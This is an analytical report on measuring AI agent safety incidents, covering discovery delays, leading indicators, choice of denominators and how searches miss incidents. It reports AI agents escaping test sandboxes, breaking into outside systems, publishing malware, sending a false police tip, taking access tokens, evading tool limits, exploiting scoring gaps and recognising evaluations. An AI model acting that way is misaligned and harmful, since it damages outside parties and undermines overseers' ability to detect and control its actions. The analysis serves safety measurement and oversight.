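Overdue corrective actions are easy to count if each has a due date and a test of completion. CyberScoop quotes three commitments that Anthropic made in July: to expand its continuous monitoring of transcripts, improve its investigation tools and check vendors more rigorously. As worded, none of these could be counted as overdue. Anthropic was stricter with a security effort that began in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

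### Measuring the delays in two cases

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to the police statement reported in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model sent the tip on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October.

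discovery delay = 18 July to 28 September = 72 days

notification delay = 28 September to 7 October = 9 days

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took almost 90% of the 81 days, so even instant notification would have saved little more than a week.

The other case involves the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, a figure that comes from an outside commentator rather than an official statement. It combines the time OpenAI took to discover the breach with the time it took to disclose it. OpenAI could have discovered the breach on day 80 and notified Australia four days later, or discovered it on day 5 and waited eleven weeks. The total delay was nearly the same in both incidents, but without a discovery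 date for the Medicare breach, we can't tell whether OpenAI needed better detectors or quicker disclosure.

Average discovery delay gets worse when a developer searches its old records and finds incidents it had missed. Suppose a developer discovers ten incidents, each after two days. It then searches its archive and finds five more, each after 100 days. The average rises from two days to about 35, although the developer now knows more about its incidents. Anthropic's autumn disclosures raise the same problem. Hoefer reports that one of Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete applications on a live US visa site across May and August. According to a White House statement in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic discovered its incidents involving government systems in late September. If those incidents include the visa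 applications, the earliest went unnoticed for roughly four months.

A developer can reduce this problem by reporting routine discoveries separately from those made in special searches. It can also stage incidents in drills and time how long its staff take to notice them. Drill results also include the incidents that nobody notices, which an average delay over discovered incidents leaves out.

Days are too coarse a unit for monitors that are supposed to stop an agent mid-run. Participants in a federal workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Similarly, in 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes (Srivastava and Sah, 2026, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*).

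Notification delays will probably shorten for reasons unrelated to any developer's own reforms. The Business Times reports that US officials said on 9 October that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. Anthropic's nine days would be three times that limit if the 72 hours were counted from discovery.

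### What federal agencies ask developers to record

Developers would already have much of the data for these indicators if they followed *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the voluntary October 2026 guidance whose definition of a near miss appeared earlier. The guidance comes from NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which works on cybersecurity. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

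The guidance centres on the "control incident", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight their operator imposed. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. But if an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident. A developer that adopts this definition will need to separately track failures that attackers cause.

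NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to establish clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses. They list severity scores as an area for future work, so each developer must devise its own scale for now.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies also want developers to keep detailed evidence, including time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator can reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning. With such logs, a developer can date an event exactly, which it must do to calculate a discovery delay. Where an investigation needs them, developers should also preserve network logs, test environments and any actions that safeguards rejected. Rejected actions are especially useful here because many are near misses.

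After an incident, developers should write an after-action report and document the decision to restart, including the risk they accepted. They should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. This check is a good test of whether a corrective action is complete, and a much better one than a manager marking it done.

None of the ten practices, as National Law Review summarises them, includes counting the runs, environments or incidents in a period. A developer could follow all ten and keep excellent records of each incident, yet still be unable to calculate a rate.

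### Whether small failures predict large ones

Using frequent failures to judge the risk of rare ones assumes that the two rise and fall together. The best-known version of this idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he proposed that out of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have concluded that reducing the small accidents at the base will reduce the serious ones in proportion.

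Critics have attacked both the evidence for Heinrich's ratio and the conclusion he drew from it. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, pointed out that Heinrich's original records are not available, so nobody can check the ratio. Since the early 1990s, recorded workplace injuries in the United States have also fallen much faster than workplace deaths, which shouldn't happen if the ratio is fixed. Companies may now report a smaller share of minor injuries, which could explain part of the gap. But Heinrich wrote about *similar* accidents, and much of the problem comes from applying his ratio to accidents that have little in common.

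A total that mixes different kinds of errors can mislead. Suppose an AI developer records 900 file-handling mistakes a quarter, of which one in 100,000 leads to a severe incident, and 100 cases in which an agent gains network access it should not have, of which one in 100 does. If the developer then halves the file mistakes while the network cases double, the total falls from 1,000 to 650, but the expected number of severe incidents rises from about one a quarter to about two.

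| | File mistakes | Network cases | All small failures | Expected severe incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| After | 450 | 200 | 650 | 2.0 |

Small failures have fallen by 35%, but the expected number of severe incidents has doubled.

BP made a similar mistake at its refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery's rate of personal injuries had been low, but injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and cuts. In 2007 an independent panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety (keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment) at its American refineries, and that this had impaired its view of the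 risk.

The refinery had better warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack. Liquid had also risen too high in the tower during most previous start-ups. Some small failures at Texas City therefore foreshadowed the disaster, but they involved the same equipment, and the refinery had not investigated them. An AI developer would repeat BP's error if it took a drop in wrong answers or rude replies as evidence that its agents were staying in their sandboxes.

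### The oil industry's tiers

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry develop common indicators of process safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754). The standard covers a single hazard, the escape of dangerous material, at every stage from weak management to disaster, and leaves out slips and falls. The right-hand column below shows one way to adapt its four tiers to an AI developer mainly worried about agents acting outside their limits.

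| Tier | In a refinery | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | An agent breaches an outside organisation |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | An agent leaves its sandbox with little or no outside effect |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as exceeding a safe operating limit | A monitor blocks an escape attempt, or an agent uses a misconfiguration without getting out |
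| 4 | Weak operating discipline, such as overdue maintenance | Unmonitored runs, overdue corrective actions |

From Tier 1 to Tier 4, the indicators cover more frequent occurrences and give earlier warning of serious incidents. The standard defines Tiers 1 and 2 uniformly, so companies can publish them as rates per 200,000 hours worked and compare them. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for internal use, because each site has its own equipment and procedures. AI developers could divide their indicators in the same way, publishing rates of breaches and escapes under a shared definition and keeping more detailed measures of their own safeguards for internal use.

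Industry guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) places near misses in Tier 3 and describes them as "generally considered" a good indicator of conditions that could lead to a severe incident. This is a professional opinion. The four tiers fix the worst flaw in the mixed triangle because they all concern the same hazard, but they do not by themselves prove that a site with fewer Tier 3 events will have fewer explosions.

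Some safety specialists would go further and rank small events by how bad they could have been. Chemical Processing's *Challenge the Illusion of Safety*, a trade podcast, recommends spending less effort investigating minor injuries and more on events that could have caused serious harm. It says up to five in six of those events go unnoticed. By that standard, the false tip deserves more attention than its outcome suggests. It did no damage because the police department's system flagged it as spam, a safeguard Anthropic had nothing to do with.

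### What would validate an AI indicator

Rao, Keller and colleagues wrote for NIST in March 2026 that validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment were at an early stage. No developer appears to have published evidence that any of the five candidate indicators predicts severe incidents.

The closest evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment on flawed training environments. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. Researchers then put the model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. It tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

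This is better evidence than Heinrich had, because Anthropic changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But another AI model simulated the result of every action, and the training concentrated on flawed environments. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a developer would improve safety by cutting the share of flawed environments from 10% to 5%. To find out, Anthropic could train otherwise identical models on mixtures with 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% flawed environments and compare their behaviour.

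For misconfigured test environments, a developer could start with its own records and compare environments with and without the fault. Knowing that a misconfiguration caused Anthropic's first three incidents isn't enough, because the same fault may be present in thousands of runs without an incident. Suppose 500 of 10,000 environments were misconfigured, and six of those had a severe incident, compared with two of the other 9,500. The rates are 1.2% and 0.02%, so severe incidents were almost 60 times as common where the fault was present. Whoever checks for faults shouldn't know which environments had incidents, since it is easy to find something wrong with a system after it has failed.

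A stronger test would be whether the indicator predicts future incidents. The developer would record it for each team and testing partner in one quarter, then see whether those with worse figures had more severe incidents in the next. One company will rarely have enough incidents for this, so several would have to pool their data under a common definition. The channels through which NIST, NSA and CISA invite reports of incidents and near misses could help, if developers also reported their denominators.

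Even a validated indicator can stop working when the models change. Srivastava and Sah offer a formula that makes the reason clear:

expected loss = probability of failure × probability that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

Misconfiguration rates mostly concern the first term. Discovery delays relate to the second, because a developer that notices a failure quickly is more likely to stop it before it does harm. The formula is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on a body of incidents. It also assumes that giving a system more autonomy does not change how often it fails, which the paper acknowledges may not always hold.

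An indicator based on the first term predicts harm only while the other two stay roughly constant. More capable agents are likely to raise the second, because they are better at finding and exploiting whatever a developer has left unsecured. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to exploit misconfigurations frequently. Suppose a developer halves its share of misconfigured environments from 10% to 5%, but its new model causes breaches in 3% of them, up from 1% with the old model. The share of all environments with a breach then rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, even though the indicator has improved. A developer would therefore have to recheck the link between its indicator and severe incidents with each new generation of models.

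## Choosing a denominator that stays comparable

Incident rates and quality indicators both divide by some amount of activity, and a developer has to decide how to count it. The management scholar Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. In his hardest example, a hospital that uses AI could divide harm to patients by the number of outputs its AI systems generate, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or the number of patient encounters in which an AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician looks at. If ten patients are harmed in 1,000 encounters with 5,000 AI-assisted decisions and 300,000 outputs, the rate is 1% per encounter, 0.2% per decision or about 0.003% per output. Santoro adds that each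 choice implies a different view of who is responsible.

An incident count without a denominator can't separate a rise in risk from a rise in use. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents. Incidents with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. If use of agents also grew sevenfold, the agents were no more dangerous per use, but we can't tell from the catalogue's counts whether it did.

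Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing denominator for AI in general in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents whose lead author works for an AI insurance company. They combined several public series into an index of incidents and several others into an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents nearly quadrupled while usage grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. The ratio still fell when they removed any one series, to between 11% and 31% of its starting value depending on the series. When they compared OpenAI's content-moderation figures with the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the ratio fell by only 12.5%, over a single year. A fall is plausible, but its size depends heavily on what goes into the index. A developer can build a much better denominator from logs of its own activity.

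### The candidates

A developer can divide its incident count by runs, transcripts, tool calls, tokens, agent-hours or users, or by only those runs in which the failure was possible. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour, so ten agents working side by side for an hour make ten agent-hours.

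These measures diverge when tasks take longer or use more agents. For example, a developer's agents might attempt a million tasks in the first quarter, with one agent working on each for about an hour, and 20 runs might contain an incident. In the second quarter, a new model attempts a million larger tasks. Each run now has a lead agent and four subagents that it starts to help, and all five work for two hours. Incidents occur in 40 of these runs.

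| Denominator | First quarter | Second quarter | First rate | Second rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 1 million | 20 per million | 40 per million | +100% |
| Users | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | None |
| Runs in which failure was possible | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | −50% |
| Transcripts | 1 million | 5 million | 20 per million | 8 per million | −60% |
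| Tool calls | 50 million | 400 million | 0.4 per million | 0.1 per million | −75% |
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 10 million | 20 per million | 4 per million | −80% |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 20 per trillion | 2 per trillion | −90% |

The developer could honestly report that its incident rate had doubled, stayed the same or fallen by 90%.

A rate of incidents per run gives a 30-hour project the same weight as a 30-second task. It will tend to rise as tasks lengthen, even if agents are just as careful from minute to minute. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If the tasks developers assign lengthen at the same pace, the average task will be about eight times as long after a year.

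Counting agent-hours adjusts for the length of runs but treats every hour as equally risky. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. In the run that put malware on PyPI, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action but didn't publish the package until about its 1,400th. Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Late hours may therefore be riskier than early ones, and a few long runs may be more dangerous than many short runs that add up to the same time. Agent-hours are also hard to compare across models, because a faster model does more in an hour.

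The number of transcripts grows whenever a developer splits work among subagents or changes how it stores logs. The number of tool calls depends on how engineers design the tools, since one script can replace 50 commands. Token counts are even less stable. Trout and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for marginal gains in performance. If a developer switches to such a model, its incident rate per token will fall whether or not its agents behave better.

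Users are easy to count, but the total doesn't show how much each one uses the system. Santoro similarly notes that an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, yet nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. User counts are also no use as a denominator for failures inside the company, and none of Anthropic's four incidents involved a customer.

The remaining option is to count only the runs in which the failure was possible, which is the denominator closest to the definition of exposure. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, show how a tester can identify these runs. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and planted text with instructions to do something else. They also logged whether the text reached the agent, since an agent can't wrongly follow an instruction it never reads. Suppose the text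 reaches an agent in 50 of 100 runs and the agent obeys it in 10. The failure rate is 10% over all runs, but 20% over the 50 in which the agent could have failed.

A developer can split its own rate into the same two factors:

incidents per run = share of runs with an opening × share of those runs that end in an incident

The narrow denominator also hides improvements that come from removing openings. Suppose 10,000 of a developer's million runs have an unintended route to the internet, and agents misuse it in 100 of them. The developer then closes nine in ten of these routes, leaving 1,000 runs with an opening and ten incidents. The rate per run has fallen by 90%, but the rate per opening is still 1%. If the developer published only the rate per opening, the repair would seem to have achieved nothing. If it had instead trained its agents to leave open routes alone, the rate per opening would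 have fallen. The developer should therefore publish both the share of runs with an opening and the rate of incidents per opening.

### Two rates from Anthropic's searches

Anthropic has reported nearly the same failures over two very different denominators. Its July search found six affected runs among 141,006. After finding a fourth incident in August, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

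6 / 141,006 = 43 per million

7 / 481,000,000 = 0.015 per million

The July rate is almost 3,000 times as high, although six of the seven affected runs appear in both calculations. Most of the difference probably arises because the larger search covered many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as training environments and subagent logs. In much of that work, Claude was not trying to attack anything.

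The units also differ, because the seven failures are counted in runs and the 481 million in transcripts. A run with ten subagents may leave 11 transcripts, so the 481 million transcripts come from a smaller number of runs. Dividing seven by 481 million therefore gives a rough sense of scale, but not the share of runs or transcripts with a failure. To calculate a proper rate, Anthropic would need to count either the runs behind those transcripts or the transcripts that contain the seven failures. The smaller figure, 141,006, is also slightly ambiguous, because Anthropic described it as a count of "evaluation runs" in July and of transcripts in its later assessment.

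The seventh run came from a set of transcripts that the July search had missed, so an updated July rate should add the run to the numerator and the whole set to the denominator. Adding only the run would give 50 per million, which is too high.

Another possible denominator is the 9.2 million transcripts, out of 481 million, that an automated first pass flagged for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A Claude model then reviewed them. This denominator gives a rate of seven in 9.2 million, or 0.76 per million. It is a poor choice because a more sensitive filter would flag more transcripts and lower the rate, even if the models hadn't changed.

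The rate of 43 per million applies to hacking tests with a possible route to the internet, and the rate of 0.015 per million applies to a vast range of internal work, so neither is a general rate at which Claude breaks into other people's systems. A customer can't use either to judge the risk of an ordinary coding session, because all four incidents happened in hacking tests that one outside partner built, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. If Anthropic counted only that partner's tests with the faulty connection, the rate would presumably be higher than 43 per million.

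A baseline can be compared with a later rate only if both use the same denominator. If Anthropic quoted the July rate for the period before its reforms and a rate over all transcripts for the period after, it could appear to have eliminated more than 99.9% of incidents even if nothing had changed.

### When the mix of tasks changes

A developer that always measures incidents per run can still get a misleading comparison if the mix of runs changes. Suppose that before a process change, 90% of its agents' runs are short tasks, with 10 incidents per million runs, and 10% are long tasks, with 100 per million. Afterwards, half are short and half are long, and the rates are 8 and 80. The overall rate has risen from 19 to 44 per million runs, even though the rate for each type of task has fallen by 20%.

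| | Short tasks: share | Short tasks: rate per million | Long tasks: share | Long tasks: rate per million | Overall rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 10 | 10% | 100 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 |
| After | 50% | 8 | 50% | 80 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 80 = 44 |

Agents have become a fifth less likely to fail at each kind of task, but their overall failure rate has more than doubled because they do many more risky tasks.

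Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they compare death rates in two countries, one of which has an older population. Their usual remedy is direct standardisation, which applies both sets of rates to a single mix:

standardised rate = sum over task types of (share in the standard mix × rate for that type)

With the old mix as the standard, the later rate is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 80 = 15.2 per million. This is a fifth below the baseline of 19, as it should be.

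The unadjusted rate of 44 is still accurate, and it matters to anyone an incident could harm, because the same number of runs will now produce more than twice as many incidents as before. The standardised rate of 15.2 isolates the change in how agents do comparable work, which a developer needs to judge new training or monitoring. Publishing both rates shows that risk grew overall even though agents improved on comparable work.

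The choice of standard mix makes no difference in this example because both kinds of task improved equally. With the new half-and-half mix, the rate falls from 55 to 44, again by a fifth. But if the rate for short tasks halves to 5 while the rate for long tasks rises to 110, the standardised rate falls from 19 to 15.5 with the old mix and rises from 55 to 57.5 with the new one. A developer could pick whichever mix it liked, so it should name the standard mix before the change and also publish the rate for each type of task.

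A developer should sort tasks by features it knows before the run starts, such as the type of work, the time limit and the permissions the agent receives. Actual run time is a worse choice because the process change may affect it. If new training makes agents give up sooner, some difficult tasks will move from the long group to the short one and alter the incident rates of both groups.

Type and length don't capture everything that makes a task risky. Lia and Dipta ran each task in its original form and again with up to four everyday hazards in its surroundings. These included an email from a friend who contradicts the user and an app that fails without making clear whether a payment went through. The task and the correct result stayed the same. On average across 16 models, the share of runs in which the agent overstated what it had done rose from 27.4% to 61.4% when every hazard that fitted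 the task was present. Two quarters with the same number of bookings and payments could therefore carry very different risks if agents met more untidy data or interfering people in one of them.

Repeating identical tasks, as Lia and Dipta did, avoids the problem. A developer could keep a fixed set of ordinary tasks and give it to each new model under the old and the new practices. But neither standardisation nor a fixed set works for entirely new kinds of work. If agents start managing cloud servers in the second quarter, that work has no earlier rate and no share in the old mix. The developer has to leave it out of the comparison, report it separately and start a new baseline for it.

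### Rates in tests and rates in use

Adversarial tests produce far higher rates than either of Anthropic's searches. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 published its malware, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 roughly 30% of the time. An 80% rate is nearly 20,000 times as high as 43 per million.

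The two figures are compatible because every run of the simulation includes an opening, so it estimates only one factor in the formula above, the share of openings that end in an incident. To get a rate per run, a developer must also know how often openings occur in real work. If one occurred in every 50,000 runs, an 80% failure rate would mean 16 incidents per million runs, and a 30% rate would mean 6. A developer can't get either factor by averaging test runs with ordinary runs.

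Even the multiplication works only if models behave the same way in tests as they do outside them. There are several reasons to doubt that they do:

- Models may recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was correct. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.
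- Safeguards differ. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company tested how the model behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards that it applies in production.
- Testers look for hard cases. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the company evaluates its models on challenging prompts, simulated adversarial users and cases that real users had flagged.

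Test rates are more useful for comparing models on equal terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large is good evidence that the models behave differently, but it doesn't show that Gemini cheats on most of its ordinary work.

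Researchers sometimes apply failure rates from tests to ordinary use because they have nothing better. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when Americans seek support with suicidal thoughts. They estimated that this happened in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Failures increased by two thirds, but the failure rate fell from 60% to 33% because the number of conversations in which users sought this support rose from 4 million to 12 million.

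OpenAI had reported from real use that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which helped with the denominator. For the failure rate, Mengesha and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's tests with "challenging" conversations. They read those results as a failure rate of about 60% until July 2025, falling to 8% by October, and applied them to ordinary conversations with all chatbots. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to handle, so the estimated number of failures is likely too high. The downward trend could still be right if the tests were harder than real use by the same factor in both years. But companies work to improve on their own tests, so test performance may have risen faster than performance in real use. Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell.

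### Why miles work for cars

Santoro names self-driving cars as the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist. A mile is the same length whichever company's software drives it, and better software doesn't make a trip ten times longer, whereas a new model can use ten times as many tokens for the same task. Almost every mile on a public road also carries some chance of a crash.

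A comparable rate depends as much on the law that requires reporting as on the unit chosen. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report each collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, and they face penalties if they don't. The state therefore gets both the collisions and the miles from the same companies under the same rules.

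*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to test how much one can learn without them. Health agencies often have to judge the course of an epidemic from patchy reports, so they sort it into phases such as acceleration and decline. The paper defines six phases for AI incidents, from no known occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and under control. It then applies the same rules to assign each month a phase, once from news-based entries in the AI Incident Database and once from the DMV's collision reports.

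The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. The formula for kappa from the comparison of coders applies here as well:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

That is barely better than chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while the researchers never put the DMV's record in the "no known occurrence" phase. Allowing for late news coverage did little to improve the agreement. The result calls for some caution because the paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates span only 74. The two sources also record different things, because companies must report minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Still, the result is a strong reason not to use public lists of AI incidents to judge whether a developer's systems are getting safer.

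The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues infer that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, accounts for the incidents. The data fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a trend at least that strong about a quarter of the time.

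Nobody reports a figure for deepfakes comparable to miles, so the same researchers had to use the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They measured popularity by the number of users who had bookmarked each project, which is a very indirect measure of how many deepfakes people make.

Miles are also an imperfect denominator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies choose different routes, vehicles and conditions, so a difference in their rates may reflect where they drive. A study of Waymo's driverless cars compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers, and Lin and colleagues stress that such a comparison depends on matching location and driving conditions. A mile on an empty motorway is a different exposure from a mile past a school at closing time,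 just as a short agent task is a different exposure from a long one.

To compare incident rates across AI models, the denominator needs a unit that stays the same size when the model changes. The best candidate may be the time a skilled person would take to do the task, which stays the same if a new model writes more tokens, divides the job among subagents or works faster. But somebody has to estimate that time, and the estimate is close to guesswork for work that no person would do by hand, such as scanning 9,000 internet addresses. Counting runs by task type and time limit is cruder, but developers can start doing it immediately.

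Each unit of work would also need labels showing whether it was training, testing or real use, whether the agent could reach the internet, what it had permission to change, and which safeguards were on. Incidents would need the same labels, so that a developer could divide the failures in a given setting by the activity in that setting. To compare companies, a regulator would have to require both figures under common definitions. California's rules for cars do this, but its reporting rules for AI incidents don't require the activity figure.

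A developer needs to label each run with its internet access and permissions at the time of the run. Lin and colleagues warn that information about exposure and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the beginning. An investigator can often reconstruct a break-in months later from the transcript of a single run, but to reconstruct the denominator, the developer would need to know how many other runs had the same access and permissions that quarter, including the hundreds of thousands in which nothing happened.

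## How many incidents the search misses

If a developer fails to find some incidents, its incident rate will be too low, however well it chooses its denominator. Anthropic searched its records repeatedly in 2026 and twice found incidents that earlier searches had missed.

### Anthropic's widening search

Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. Until then its count had been zero. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the testing partner, knew that the test machines could reach the internet, and the two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal didn't alert Anthropic.

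Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent for the July search of 141,006 runs. The agent missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering records for METR's independent investigation, and it contained a fourth incident.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 knocked out its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from quitting. It then broke into an outside organisation's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget.

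The July search missed this incident because it never covered the transcript. A search can also cover the right transcript and fail to recognise what happened in it, so the share of incidents that a developer detects has two parts:

share detected = share of incidents in the records searched × share of those that the search recognises

If a search covers the records of 80% of incidents and recognises 90% of those, it finds 72% of all incidents. Testing how well the search recognises incidents would never reveal the 20% whose records it doesn't cover. To find gaps in coverage, a developer needs to compare the transcripts it searched with a separate list of every run it launched, for example from the system that allocates computing time.

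The fourth incident also changes the baseline for the first quarter. It happened in January, while the incidents from the July search dated from April or later. If Anthropic had calculated a first-quarter baseline at the end of July, it would have been zero, and no later quarter could have had a lower rate.

Anthropic then ran its much wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

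The wider search is much better evidence than the July search that few serious break-ins remain undiscovered. It also found all four known incidents again, which is a useful test but a small one, because a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The test is also weaker because Anthropic knew what the four looked like before it began the search. An incident that left no trace of internet access in its transcript would never have reached the second stage, so the search would have missed it.

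On 9 October Anthropic reported a set of milder cases. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains that the review had started with hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic later added tests that search live websites, its own staff's use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. It reported four types of behaviour, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives examples:

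- **Running commands on other people's servers.** When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the site's code and used it to run its calculations on the university's server.
- **Submitting real forms.** The false tip to the Philadelphia police belongs here. In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy became unavailable.
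- **Getting round access restrictions.** Claude Mythos 5 took a working access token from a local government's property map and used it to query the map's server directly. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* adds that the task was to work out where somebody had taken a photo.
- **Evading limits on its own tools.** Several models used link-shortening services to get past a length limit that Anthropic had set to block unwanted actions.

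Anthropic considers these cases far less serious than the four break-ins, and The Business Times quotes it as saying they had "minimal real-world impact". But running commands on a university's server without permission is an incident under any definition that covers unauthorised effects on outside systems. Anthropic's earlier statement that it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity" was true, but it was consistent with any number of milder ones.

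| Search | Records | Result | What it revealed about the previous search |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs of hacking tests | Three incidents | There had been no comparable search, and the count was zero |
| August | A batch that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January | It had not covered all the relevant runs |
| Wider scan | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents | No further cases as severe came to light |
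| Results of 9 October | Tests on live websites, internal use and training | Four types of milder behaviour | Its result had covered only severe cases |

The count may rise again, because Anthropic plans to disclose new cases as it scans more transcripts, according to Search Engine Journal. Any baseline from these searches is therefore provisional, and Anthropic would need to publish it with the date of the search, the records it covered and the lowest severity it counted.

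### Voluntary reports and active search

Hospitals have long relied on staff to report mistakes, and researchers have measured how many they miss. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, applied three methods to the same 795 patient records from three large American hospitals: voluntary staff reports, the Patient Safety Indicators (US government rules for identifying likely complications from hospital billing codes), and the Global Trigger Tool.

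With this tool, trained reviewers search a patient's record for triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong. Examples include an unplanned return to surgery and an order for a drug that reverses an opioid overdose. A trigger doesn't prove harm, so the reviewer reads the surrounding notes to judge whether medical care injured the patient. A doctor then checks the finding.

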